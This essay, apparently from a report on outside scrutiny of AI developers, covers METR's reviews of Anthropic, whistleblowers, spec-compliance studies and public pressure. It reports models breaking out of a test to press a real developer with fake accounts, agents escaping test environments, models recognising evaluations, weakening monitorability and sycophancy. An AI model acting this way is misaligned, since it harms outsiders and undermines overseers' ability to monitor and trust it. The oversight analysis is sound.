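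In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. It also argues that the misalignment it already knows about would do little harm, and that any severe misalignment it has missed is very unlikely to affect everything a model does. If a model did have such hidden, pervasive misalignment, Anthropic would rely on monitoring and other safeguards. It is less sure of these, and says only that they are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

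Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the internal version of the report, and they describe the review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It removed nothing, and its comments led to minor changes that did not affect the conclusions.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and that the risk was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models not being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less on the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one. If models are safe mainly because their abilities are limited, the argument that the risk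 is low weakens as they improve.

The public version also left out examples that led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Anthropic has a reasonable motive for some such omissions, because a public description of how to get around its monitoring could end up in the training data of later models. Still, a careful reader could have read the whole public version and come away too confident in the monitoring. The public learned of this problem only from METR's review, and still cannot see the examples.

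METR's earlier reviews had led Anthropic to change at least the text of its reports. METR (2026) concluded in May that the company's February report did not adequately support its claims about the risks of using AI to automate research. METR later published an updated review alongside the original, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report to reflect the changes they had discussed. An auditor achieves something by getting a weak argument rewritten, but the rewrite does not necessarily make the model safer.

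### More access and more redactions

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk assessment team, along with company hardware and a place to work. According to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), Anthropic has no veto over the risk analyses these staff publish.

METR's next big study examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters for oversight because faster research leaves outsiders less time to examine one model before the next exists. Between 12 August and 29 October, Anthropic showed METR test scores for unreleased models and internal measurements of training, and let it interview researchers. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives a useful account of what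 was made public.

In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research a good deal, though by less than a factor of two. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The published sentence was accurate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.3.

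Most of METR's team thought that Anthropic was improving its models on clearly defined tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. Their main analysis used a combined score from many benchmarks and gave 1.9, but other reasonable assumptions about the tasks' difficulty gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The team therefore relied on other evidence to narrow the range.

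Much of that other evidence is secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and said that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but said the redacted details could show other developers how to go faster.

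The public has a useful second opinion but cannot follow the reasoning behind it. Someone who distrusts Anthropic can trust METR instead. Ulrich Beck's critics described this circle, in which citizens who doubt one group of specialists can only turn to another.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. It differed in finding it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

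Other developers have also given METR access, for a shorter time. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the danger that AI agents working inside a company might start operating outside its control, which METR carried out for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). None of the three companies that later got an F from the Future of Life Institute took part, and outsiders generally know least about the developers that score worst.

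### What a British test uncovered

Governments test models as well. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within a government department, examines many of the leading models before release. On 4 August 2026 it reported that one of its tests had gone wrong. The test was a hacking exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on, which was then its normal practice, and the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general products were off.

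Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that in nine of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). AISI and Anthropic each analysed the incident and published their findings together in October. The public therefore had accounts from both the company that built the model and a body with no reason to protect it, which is rare in this field.

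Preparing to be examined also led Anthropic to find an incident it had overlooked. In July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, it had disclosed three other incidents in which its models got into real computer systems during tests. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, it came across a set that the search had missed and found a fourth incident there. This incident dated from January, so it had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

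### Models that recognise a test

Officials in Puerto Rico behaved better when they knew an audit was due and relaxed afterwards. AI models may behave similarly, since they can often tell that a situation is artificial. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

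Good behaviour in such a test is weak evidence about behaviour elsewhere. The result looks the same whether the model is well trained or has identified the situation as a test. AISI and Anthropic ran into this problem after the hacking incident. XenoSpectrum reports that both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model they had tried, but they disagreed about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they had detected that they were being watched.

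The figure of 96% does not show how serious the problem is. Evaluators also need to know how often the model suspects a test when real people are using it, and whether its conduct changes when it does. A model that suspected a test in nearly all of its ordinary work might behave much the same in both settings, just as a driver who imagines speed cameras everywhere is fairly safe even on roads without them. Anthropic lists the problem as a limitation in its August report and acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. METR (2026) had raised a similar concern in March, in its review of an earlier Anthropic report.

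An alternative is to watch models while they do real work. Developers often use one AI model to monitor another, reading both its actions and the text in which it plans them. But this is becoming less dependable too. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that make models possible to monitor and found that many were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. This monitoring is also mostly done by developers on their own models, so outsiders depend on being told the results.

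### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

Outsiders see so little that they depend heavily on insiders who are willing to talk. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. According to the Associated Press story *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company told the public that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

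The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and answered that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had already discouraged others from disagreeing openly about safety.

Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without seeing what the researchers sent and what they had permission to send. Both could be partly true, since an employee may break a confidentiality rule while raising a real concern. Either way, an OpenAI engineer deciding how frankly to answer an evaluator's question now has a reason to say less.

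Two recent laws protect some people in this position. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees for reporting a danger. It covers staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, provided they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The Act defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over a billion dollars of damage in a single incident. Large developers must also give staff an anonymous way to report concerns internally.

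The European Union's protection is broader in some respects. Since August 2026, its general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The directive protects anyone who learned of a breach through work, including contractors and former employees. If a whistleblower is dismissed, the employer must prove it had another reason. Whistleblowers may go straight to the authorities, but the directive sets stricter conditions for protecting those who go to the press, for example that the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent.

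These laws might not have helped in a dispute like the one at OpenAI. The Californian Act protects reports to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities and to people inside the company with the power to act. It does not protect reports to METR, which probably understands the technical evidence better than most prosecutors do. The laws also offer little protection to someone worried about a model's values. If an employee discovered that a company was quietly training its model to be more flattering than its specification allows, the Californian Act would probably not cover the report. Flattery does not cause the kind of harm the Act covers, such as injuring 50 people in one incident, and a specification is usually a statement of intent with no legal force.

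### Comparing models with their published values

None of the six areas in the Future of Life Institute's index is devoted to a model's values, and METR's reviews concern catastrophic risk. That leaves most of a typical specification unexamined, including how the model should handle politics, flattery or a user who wants a second opinion about a doctor. Anyone with an account can test these behaviors by questioning the model, without access to the company's internal workings.

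*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) systematically tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements from the developers' published specifications. AI models wrote requests to test each statement, and a developer's own model judged whether the answers complied. This standard is deliberately modest, because a company's models should at least be able to satisfy a judge that the same company built. Even so, *SpecEval* found compliance gaps of up to 20%. The real gaps could be larger, because a judge from the same company may share the blind spots of the models it is judging.

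Sometimes the problem is in the specification. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, by Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), tested 12 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on a huge number of requests that set two reasonable values against each other, such as a company's profits and fairness to its poorer customers. The models' responses diverged significantly in more than 70,000 cases. OpenAI's models broke the company's Model Spec much more often in these cases than in others, which suggests that the text contradicts itself or leaves the choice open. The AI models used to judge compliance also often disagreed about what the Model Spec required. Some of the researchers worked at Anthropic, so this was only partly an outside test, but others could easily copy its method.

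Political slant has had more attention, probably because people care about it even if they have never heard of a model specification. In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) showed about 10,000 Americans pairs of answers from 24 models to 30 political questions and collected about 180,000 judgments. People saw nearly all the models as left-leaning, and many Democrats agreed with Republicans about this. When the researchers instructed the models to be neutral, people found the answers less slanted.

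This method measures what readers perceive, and an accurate answer can seem slanted to someone who dislikes the facts. It also depends on readers' standards, which years of using AI may change. SpecEval instead compares models with a written text.

Governments have started to test this kind of ordinary conduct, but only in a few cases. In June 2026 AISI released RealityTest, which uses the sort of questions real users ask to check whether AI systems say they are AI when asked. It covers both text and speech in five languages. Models have less chance to behave unusually well in a test like this than in most safety tests, because an ordinary request, such as one for help with a cover letter, looks the same to the model whether it comes from a job seeker or a researcher.

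But all these tests examine a finished product. If a model discourages people from investing in nuclear power, a tester can document the tendency without learning its cause. It may be an accident of the training data, a habit of the people who rated the answers, or a deliberate choice that the company left out of its specification, and each would call for a different complaint. Companies are least willing to share the records that could identify the cause, as the Stanford index found with training data.

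Outsiders also test models late. Ahmed, Zhang, Westwood and their colleagues all studied models from 2025 or earlier, which most people no longer use, and repeating the studies takes months. Academics cannot test a model that a company has not released. Anthropic uses Claude models to help train later ones, so if the values of a model used only inside the company drifted, they could shape its public successor before anyone outside had tested either model.

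## Who has made an AI developer stop, change course or answer for harm?

Finding a fault in an AI model achieves little unless somebody can make the developer correct it. Ordinary people can't vote on a model or veto its release, but customers can leave the developer, towns can refuse its buildings, employees can resign, and courts and regulators can make it pay. People tried all of these in 2025 and 2026, and some won within days. Most of their victories changed a product, a building site or a company's structure, and only a few changed how a model behaves.

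### The users who rejected a flattering model

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to VentureBeat (2025), users, AI experts and former technology executives complained because the model was supporting delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

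The complaints probably led OpenAI to withdraw the update. Before the release, some of its testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company went ahead because its standard tests and a trial with users looked good. It changed its mind only after the public reacted. It also had little reason to resist, since it could bring back the previous version and users were holding it to its own published Model Spec, which already included a rule against sycophancy.

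Users had also helped to cause the problem. OpenAI had added their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its training signals, and it believes this weakened the signals that had kept flattery in check. Someone can rate a flattering answer highly and still dislike a model trained on millions of such ratings. In its first statement on the withdrawal, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

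### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Many users demanded the old model back. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes one who wrote that GPT-4o had helped with anxiety and depression and had a warmth that felt human. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, seemed surprised by how attached people were. Some subscribers cancelled, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying customers (Ticong, 2025, *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*). According to VentureBeat, Altman promised "plenty of notice" if the company ever removed it again.

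The threat of losing subscribers explains this reversal fairly well. It is harder to tell whether the users were judging the model's values or had simply grown used to them. Some complaints had nothing to do with attachment, such as those about GPT-5's message limits. But a user who says GPT-4o listened patiently and didn't rush to give advice is saying how a model should treat people, which is a judgment on its values. That user may also have learned to want this patience from months of talking to GPT-4o.

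The April complaints are therefore stronger evidence than the August ones. The August users were also objecting, but they were expressing approval of a model they had grown used to.

Researchers could partly separate judgment from habit by showing unlabelled answers from both models to people who had never used either. If they also preferred GPT-4o's manner, habit could not fully explain the preference. Even then, an answer that comforts a depressed person in the moment may not help them over a year.

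OpenAI could satisfy its customers without settling any of this. It restored the old model and promised to make GPT-5 warmer. In January 2026 it gave about two weeks' notice that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. At ChatGPT's size that could mean several hundred thousand people. Some of them protested again, but OpenAI went ahead. The remaining users may have been as attached to the model as ever, but OpenAI now risked losing far fewer customers.

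### Boycotts and hunger strikes

In a boycott, customers use the threat of leaving to make a political demand. Early in 2026 a campaign called QuitGPT asked people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions, at first because OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had donated to a group supporting President Trump. The campaign grew quickly at the end of February, when OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon just after a dispute between the government and Anthropic. The organisers claimed more than 1.5 million participants, but they counted people who had signed a pledge or shared a message as well as those who had cancelled.

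Within days Altman conceded that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI kept the contract but added wording against intentional surveillance of Americans at home. The boycott was probably only one reason for the change, since AI researchers and legal experts were also criticising the contract.

Protesters who ask a company to stop building more powerful AI have achieved less. In September 2025 the activist Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco to demand that it stop, but the company continued. The French protesters of 2006 could win because parliament could repeal a law without giving up anything essential, whereas Reichstadter was asking a company to abandon its main business while its competitors continued theirs.

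### Towns that refuse data centres

AI developers also need large data centers, and local people often have a formal say over where these are built. An American town council can refuse to rezone a field, which makes it a veto player in Tsebelis's sense. Residents can influence the council even if they have no way to influence how a model is trained.

Some voters have used elections to oppose data centres. In Cascade Locks, Oregon, voters recalled two port officials in June 2023 for supporting a $100 million data centre, and the new board cancelled it a month later. In 2024, voters in Warrenton, Virginia, removed every council member who had supported a data centre for Amazon. Both cases appear in *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, a report by Data Center Watch, a research project run by the AI intelligence company 10a Labs.

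Data Center Watch counts a project as blocked if the authorities refuse it or the developer withdraws it because of local opposition, and as delayed if it has fallen behind schedule but the developer is still seeking approval. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) reports a record 75 projects blocked or delayed in the first three months of the year. The number fell to 45 in the second quarter, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026), though these made up more than half of the large projects that Data Center Watch started tracking in that period.

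Gutierrez (2026), in *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers*, used a stricter method for the climate company Carbon Direct, now called Relae, counting only large or explicitly AI-related projects that had stopped or stalled as a direct result of opposition. Projects that failed for other reasons, such as trouble connecting to the electricity grid, were left out. Relae found that opposition had stopped 16 projects in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier, according to *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026). *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) puts the investment halted in that quarter at $64 billion.

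| Source | Period | What it counts | Projects | Announced value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | January to March 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 75 | About $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch, in TechSpot | April to June 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Relae, in Johnson and McLaren | July to September 2026 | Stopped by opposition | 16 | About $64 billion |
| Gutierrez | January 2024 to May 2026 | Stopped or stalled directly by opposition | 46 | $137–172 billion |

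Relae's count leaves out most of the delays that Data Center Watch includes, so the drop from 45 projects to 16 does not mean that opposition weakened in the summer. The dollar figures are also less reliable than they look. Data Center Watch's first report valued the blocked projects at $18 billion, including $14 billion for one plan near Buckeye, Arizona. The developer, Tract, withdrew that plan in May 2024 and announced a similar project in the same area three months later, this time with the mayor's support. Data Center Watch treats the second plan as a separate project, so the first still counts as blocked.

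Tract's move seems typical. Professor Aldrich, quoted in Northeastern University's *Economist Snapshot*, says developers who meet organised resistance relocate and carry on building. Construction starts were still rising in autumn 2026, according to Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring*. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) attributes delays to limited power supplies and shortages of grid equipment as well as opposition.

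The refusals do not protect everyone equally. Gutierrez found that the communities that won were close to the American average, though slightly whiter and with modestly higher incomes. Poorer communities with more non-white residents were almost entirely absent. If developers move to places where fewer people can organise, one town's victory may shift the burden to another. State rules would limit this problem. Some governments now restrict data centres before anyone proposes one, according to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026). In Maine, a statewide ban fell one vote short in the House.

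Residents mostly worry about electricity bills, water, noise and property values. In the seven disputes that Gutierrez examined closely, they complained most consistently about secrecy, including non-disclosure agreements and developers who would not say which company would use the building. These are good reasons to refuse a data centre, but they have little to do with what the models inside it are trained to do, so a town could turn away a careful AI developer and a reckless one for the same reason.

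### Charities and two attorneys general

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit and later set up a for-profit company under the non-profit's control. In December 2024 it proposed a new structure that would have ended that control. A coalition of Californian charities and community groups, EyesOnOpenAI, asked the state's attorney general to protect the assets OpenAI had built up as a charity. Former OpenAI employees, law professors and AI researchers published an open letter, *Not For Private Gain*, which asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan.

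The critics needed the attorneys general because American states largely leave the supervision of charities to them. OpenAI is based in California and incorporated in Delaware, so the attorneys general of both states could challenge the change in court. The associations alerted these officials to the problem, as in the "fire alarm" oversight that McCubbins and Schwartz described.

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the non-profit would keep control after all. It said it decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general. In October both officials allowed a revised plan to go ahead on conditions. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the for-profit company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security questions, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not the shareholders' financial interests. The foundation's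 safety committee can halt the release of a model.

The attorneys general probably had more influence than the coalition. Some of OpenAI's funding depended on completing the restructuring, so a long legal fight with two states would have put that money at risk. OpenAI was also defending a lawsuit by Elon Musk, one of its founders, who wanted to block the change. The coalition made the issue public early and gave the officials detailed arguments, but nobody can say exactly how much that mattered.

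The coalition did not get everything it wanted. It had asked for the charitable assets to go to an independent body, but when the deal closed, nearly all of the foundation's directors also sat on the board of the company they were supposed to oversee. The conditions also specify who may stop a dangerous model, but not how an acceptable one should behave.

### Employees who wrote to Washington

Employees know more about a developer's work than outsiders do, and a company can't easily replace its best researchers. In 2018 thousands of Google employees asked their chief executive to withdraw the company from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and some resigned over it. Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in 2025.

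The largest recent letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but does not ask any company to slow down now. When it appeared on 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies had signed it, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and the number later passed 1,300. The signatories warn that AI could soon automate AI research and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results.

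Company leaders also signed the letter, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories argued that no company could safely slow down alone because its competitors would overtake it. Some wanted more than the letter asked for. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that developers should start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

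Several executives then also supported slower development or stricter limits. The day after the letter appeared, Altman said he had discussed the need to slow AI development, according to Axios (*AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). In September Amodei called for developers to improve their models' abilities more slowly (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026), and Altman and Musk responded favourably. In November Amodei proposed principles for legislation, including mandatory risk assessments and a government power to block risky training (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). On 1 December Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for strict limits (VandeHei and Allen, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, 2026).

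The letter's influence is hard to separate from other causes. In September Amodei gave the recent speed of AI progress as a main reason for the change of mind, and that speed had presumably worried the employees too. The government did not do what the employees asked in the months that followed. Basu (2026), in *Washington's AI paralysis*, described agreement on federal regulation that year as almost unimaginable, and PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) found that neither Trump nor Congress was in a hurry.

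In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry regulate itself and points out that Amodei's company was winning the race it proposed to slow. A leading company may sincerely fear an accident and also benefit from rules that make it harder for rivals to catch up. There is less reason to suspect this motive in the employees' letter because it came from several rival companies, though those companies might all gain from rules that keep out newcomers.

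### Parents who sued

Lawsuits can make a developer answer for harm. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, took his own life in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, a service where users talk to chatbots that play characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google, which had close business ties to it. The defendants argued that the constitutional right to free speech protected what the chatbot had written. In May 2025 the judge declined to accept this argument at that stage and let most of Garcia's claims proceed.

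In November 2025 Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. By then it also faced new Californian rules on companion chatbots and an inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, so Garcia's lawsuit was only one of several causes. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. The settlement spared the families a trial, but as a result no jury decided whether the chatbot's design had contributed to Sewell's death.

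Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT for months. They argue that OpenAI designed GPT-4o in a way that encouraged dependence. That October, after comparing dated versions of the Model Spec, which sets out the model's published values, they added a claim that OpenAI had relaxed its rules for conversations about self-harm to keep users engaged. OpenAI denies causing Adam's death and says that he got around its safeguards. The company introduced parental controls a month after the Raines sued. Seven more lawsuits against it followed in November.

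The Raines' use of the Model Spec shows that old copies of such documents can be useful as evidence. Even without legal force, a specification can help a court decide what a developer knew about a danger and what it chose to do. It is harder to prove that the model's behavior caused a death, because a death can have many causes.

Developers pay more readily when the law defines the wrong precisely. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a claim by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. American copyright law sets damages for each work, so the company could estimate what it might lose at trial. The judge had already ruled that training a model on lawfully acquired books was fair use, and the settlement did not require Anthropic to change how Claude behaves.

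### Regulators who can stop a model

Governments can act before a court finds anyone at fault. Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with US export controls, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials concluded that it had similar capabilities. No boycott or protest had stopped a leading model so completely, and officials acted for their own reasons, without a public campaign.

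In January 2026 public anger and official action together led Musk's company xAI to restrict its chatbot, Grok. People had been using Grok to produce sexualised images of real women and children. Victims and campaigners publicised the images, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and the British media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation. xAI had ignored complaints for some time, but once it risked being shut out of whole countries, it said within days that it would prevent Grok from editing photographs to put real people in revealing clothing.

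The European Commission may soon use its new powers over general-purpose models. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, it is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents got out of test environments and attacked other organisations. The investigations could open in December 2026 or slip to January. In October the Commission asked both companies for more detail, including whether the agents had affected any organisations in the EU, and in early December it was still assessing their replies.

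The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its yearly sales for breaking the AI Act. Its case over the two incidents is uncertain because both happened during tests, and the Act exempts research. Stanciuc reports that the Commission might treat them as failures to assess risk during internal research, but legal experts doubt that the Act covers such failures. If they are right, the public would have little protection from a model during research and testing, when its developer knows least about it.

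### The state as the critic

In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon objected to a developer having too much influence over how its model could be used. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that keeps a supplier out of defence work.

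In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But in September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, accepting the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

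Both sides could claim to be protecting the public. The Pentagon had a better claim than Anthropic to decide how to defend the country, because it was part of an elected government. But Anthropic's limit on surveillance would have protected citizens from that government, much as Madison or Constant would have wanted. Citizens had almost no part in the decision, though some of those who left ChatGPT at the time evidently sided with Anthropic.

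### What the pressure changed

| Case | What changed | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering GPT-4o update | Model values | The previous version, then new training by OpenAI |
| Removal of GPT-4o | A product | The old model, for about six months |
| ChatGPT boycott | Terms of a contract | New wording agreed with the Pentagon |
| Data-centre refusals | Sites | Sometimes a similar project nearby |
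| OpenAI's restructuring | Corporate form | A structure agreed with two attorneys general |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | No binding rules so far | Proposals for legislation |
| Lawsuits over teenagers' deaths | Mainly products for minors | Restrictions the companies designed |
| Images made by Grok | Model values | Limits the company wrote |
| European investigations | Nothing yet | Not settled |
| Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic | A supplier | A contract with OpenAI |

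In both of the clear changes to model values, anyone could see the fault in a single conversation or picture and show it to others. Almost everyone agreed it was a fault, and the developer could correct it without giving up much. Most disagreements about model values are harder to resolve. A model that leans slightly to one side in politics, or defers a little too much to its developer, produces no single answer shocking enough to start a campaign, and many users may like it as it is.

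Even successful critics rarely chose what came next. Towns could refuse a data centre without agreeing on where it should go instead. In April 2025, people with very different tastes could all reject a model that praised everything they said, but OpenAI then decided how warm or blunt its successor should be. Many of them disliked the tone it had chosen when GPT-5 was released that August.

OpenAI's restructuring is the main exception, because outsiders put their own terms into a binding agreement. Two elected attorneys general with legal authority over OpenAI negotiated those terms.

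## What would AI watchdogs need for their scrutiny to confer legitimacy?

Most of the journalists, academics and evaluators who examine AI developers have neither an electoral mandate nor legal authority over them. Outsiders have inspected ordinary companies closely for decades, so those companies are a useful guide to what scrutiny can achieve without either.

### What auditors left alone in ordinary companies

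In a chapter on the economy (pp. 274–289), Rosanvallon finds counter-democracy more developed in business than in politics. American agencies were already rating commercial credit during the financial crisis of 1837. Auditors now certify companies' accounts, American law protects employees who report fraud, and shareholders who distrust the managers can sell their shares.

Reformers in the 1960s had hoped that people would help run companies. François Bloch-Lainé, a French civil servant, proposed that elected leaders should run industrial firms and answer to an assembly of workers, consumers and shareholders. Rosanvallon thinks such plans had clearly failed by the 1980s and that few people missed them, because people by then expected more from keeping companies in check than from helping to run them.

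Meanwhile the gap between managers' pay and ordinary workers' pay widened. Rosanvallon gives no figures and doesn't claim that auditing caused this. But a company can become more transparent while its pay becomes more unequal, because an auditor's job is to check whether it has reported its wages honestly, not to decide whether they are fair. Fairness is a political question about how to divide what the company earns.

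An AI developer could end up in a similar position. Suppose it published its model specification, training data and instructions to raters, and independent tests found that the model followed the specification perfectly. Suppose also that, under the specification, the model had to favour the businesses that pay for it over those businesses' customers. Everyone could see this rule and complain about it, but the auditors would have no fault to report, because the model was doing what the developer had promised. The public would still have had no part in choosing the rule.

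In his chapter, Rosanvallon also warns about letting an industry watch itself. Banks judge risk partly by looking at what other banks think, so they can all make the same mistake. The economists he follows therefore want an outside supervisor with the power to compel the banks. According to *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026), Elon Musk suggested in September 2026 that American and Chinese AI companies could review each other's models. Rivals would have a motive to find faults, but they train their models in similar ways, so they could easily overlook a fault they all shared.

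### When checking becomes a ritual

Outside supervision can also become an empty routine. In *The Audit Society*, Michael Power, who teaches accounting at the London School of Economics, described the rapid expansion of auditing in Britain and North America from the early 1980s, as it spread from company accounts to medicine, teaching and the environment. He argued that people were expecting more from audits than auditors could deliver. Auditors can rarely inspect the work itself, so they inspect the organisation's own system for controlling it. A hospital may pass because it has a hand-washing policy and a signed form for every ward, even if the doctors don't wash their hands. Power called such audits "rituals of verification". They comfort the public and encourage organisations to do whatever is easiest to document.

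AI evaluation has not gone that far. METR's reviewers, for example, thought that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. But the conditions for ritual are in place. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given leading developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what evaluators working inside a company should see or how they should report it. An auditor who has to start quickly and without an agreed standard will be tempted to check only that the company has a policy.

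The best reply to Power is that even a ritual audit leaves records, which others may use for purposes the auditor never intended. Anthropic found its overlooked hacking incident while gathering transcripts for METR, and the Raine family's lawyers built a claim on old copies of the Model Spec. Power has also become less pessimistic. *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (Power, 2019) studies how audit trails keep auditing going and concludes that auditing does not necessarily undermine an organisation's values and "may be value-enhancing". But records are useful only if outsiders can obtain them, and they often become useful after the harm is done.

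### Who pays the watchdogs?

Watchdogs who accuse developers of serving their own interests should expect questions about their own. METR says it takes no funding from the leading AI companies, though it has disclosed that developers gave it free access to models and computing credits for its tests. Its personal ties to the companies are closer than its financial ones. Curi reports that METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that one of the lead investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee also recently left to work at METR.

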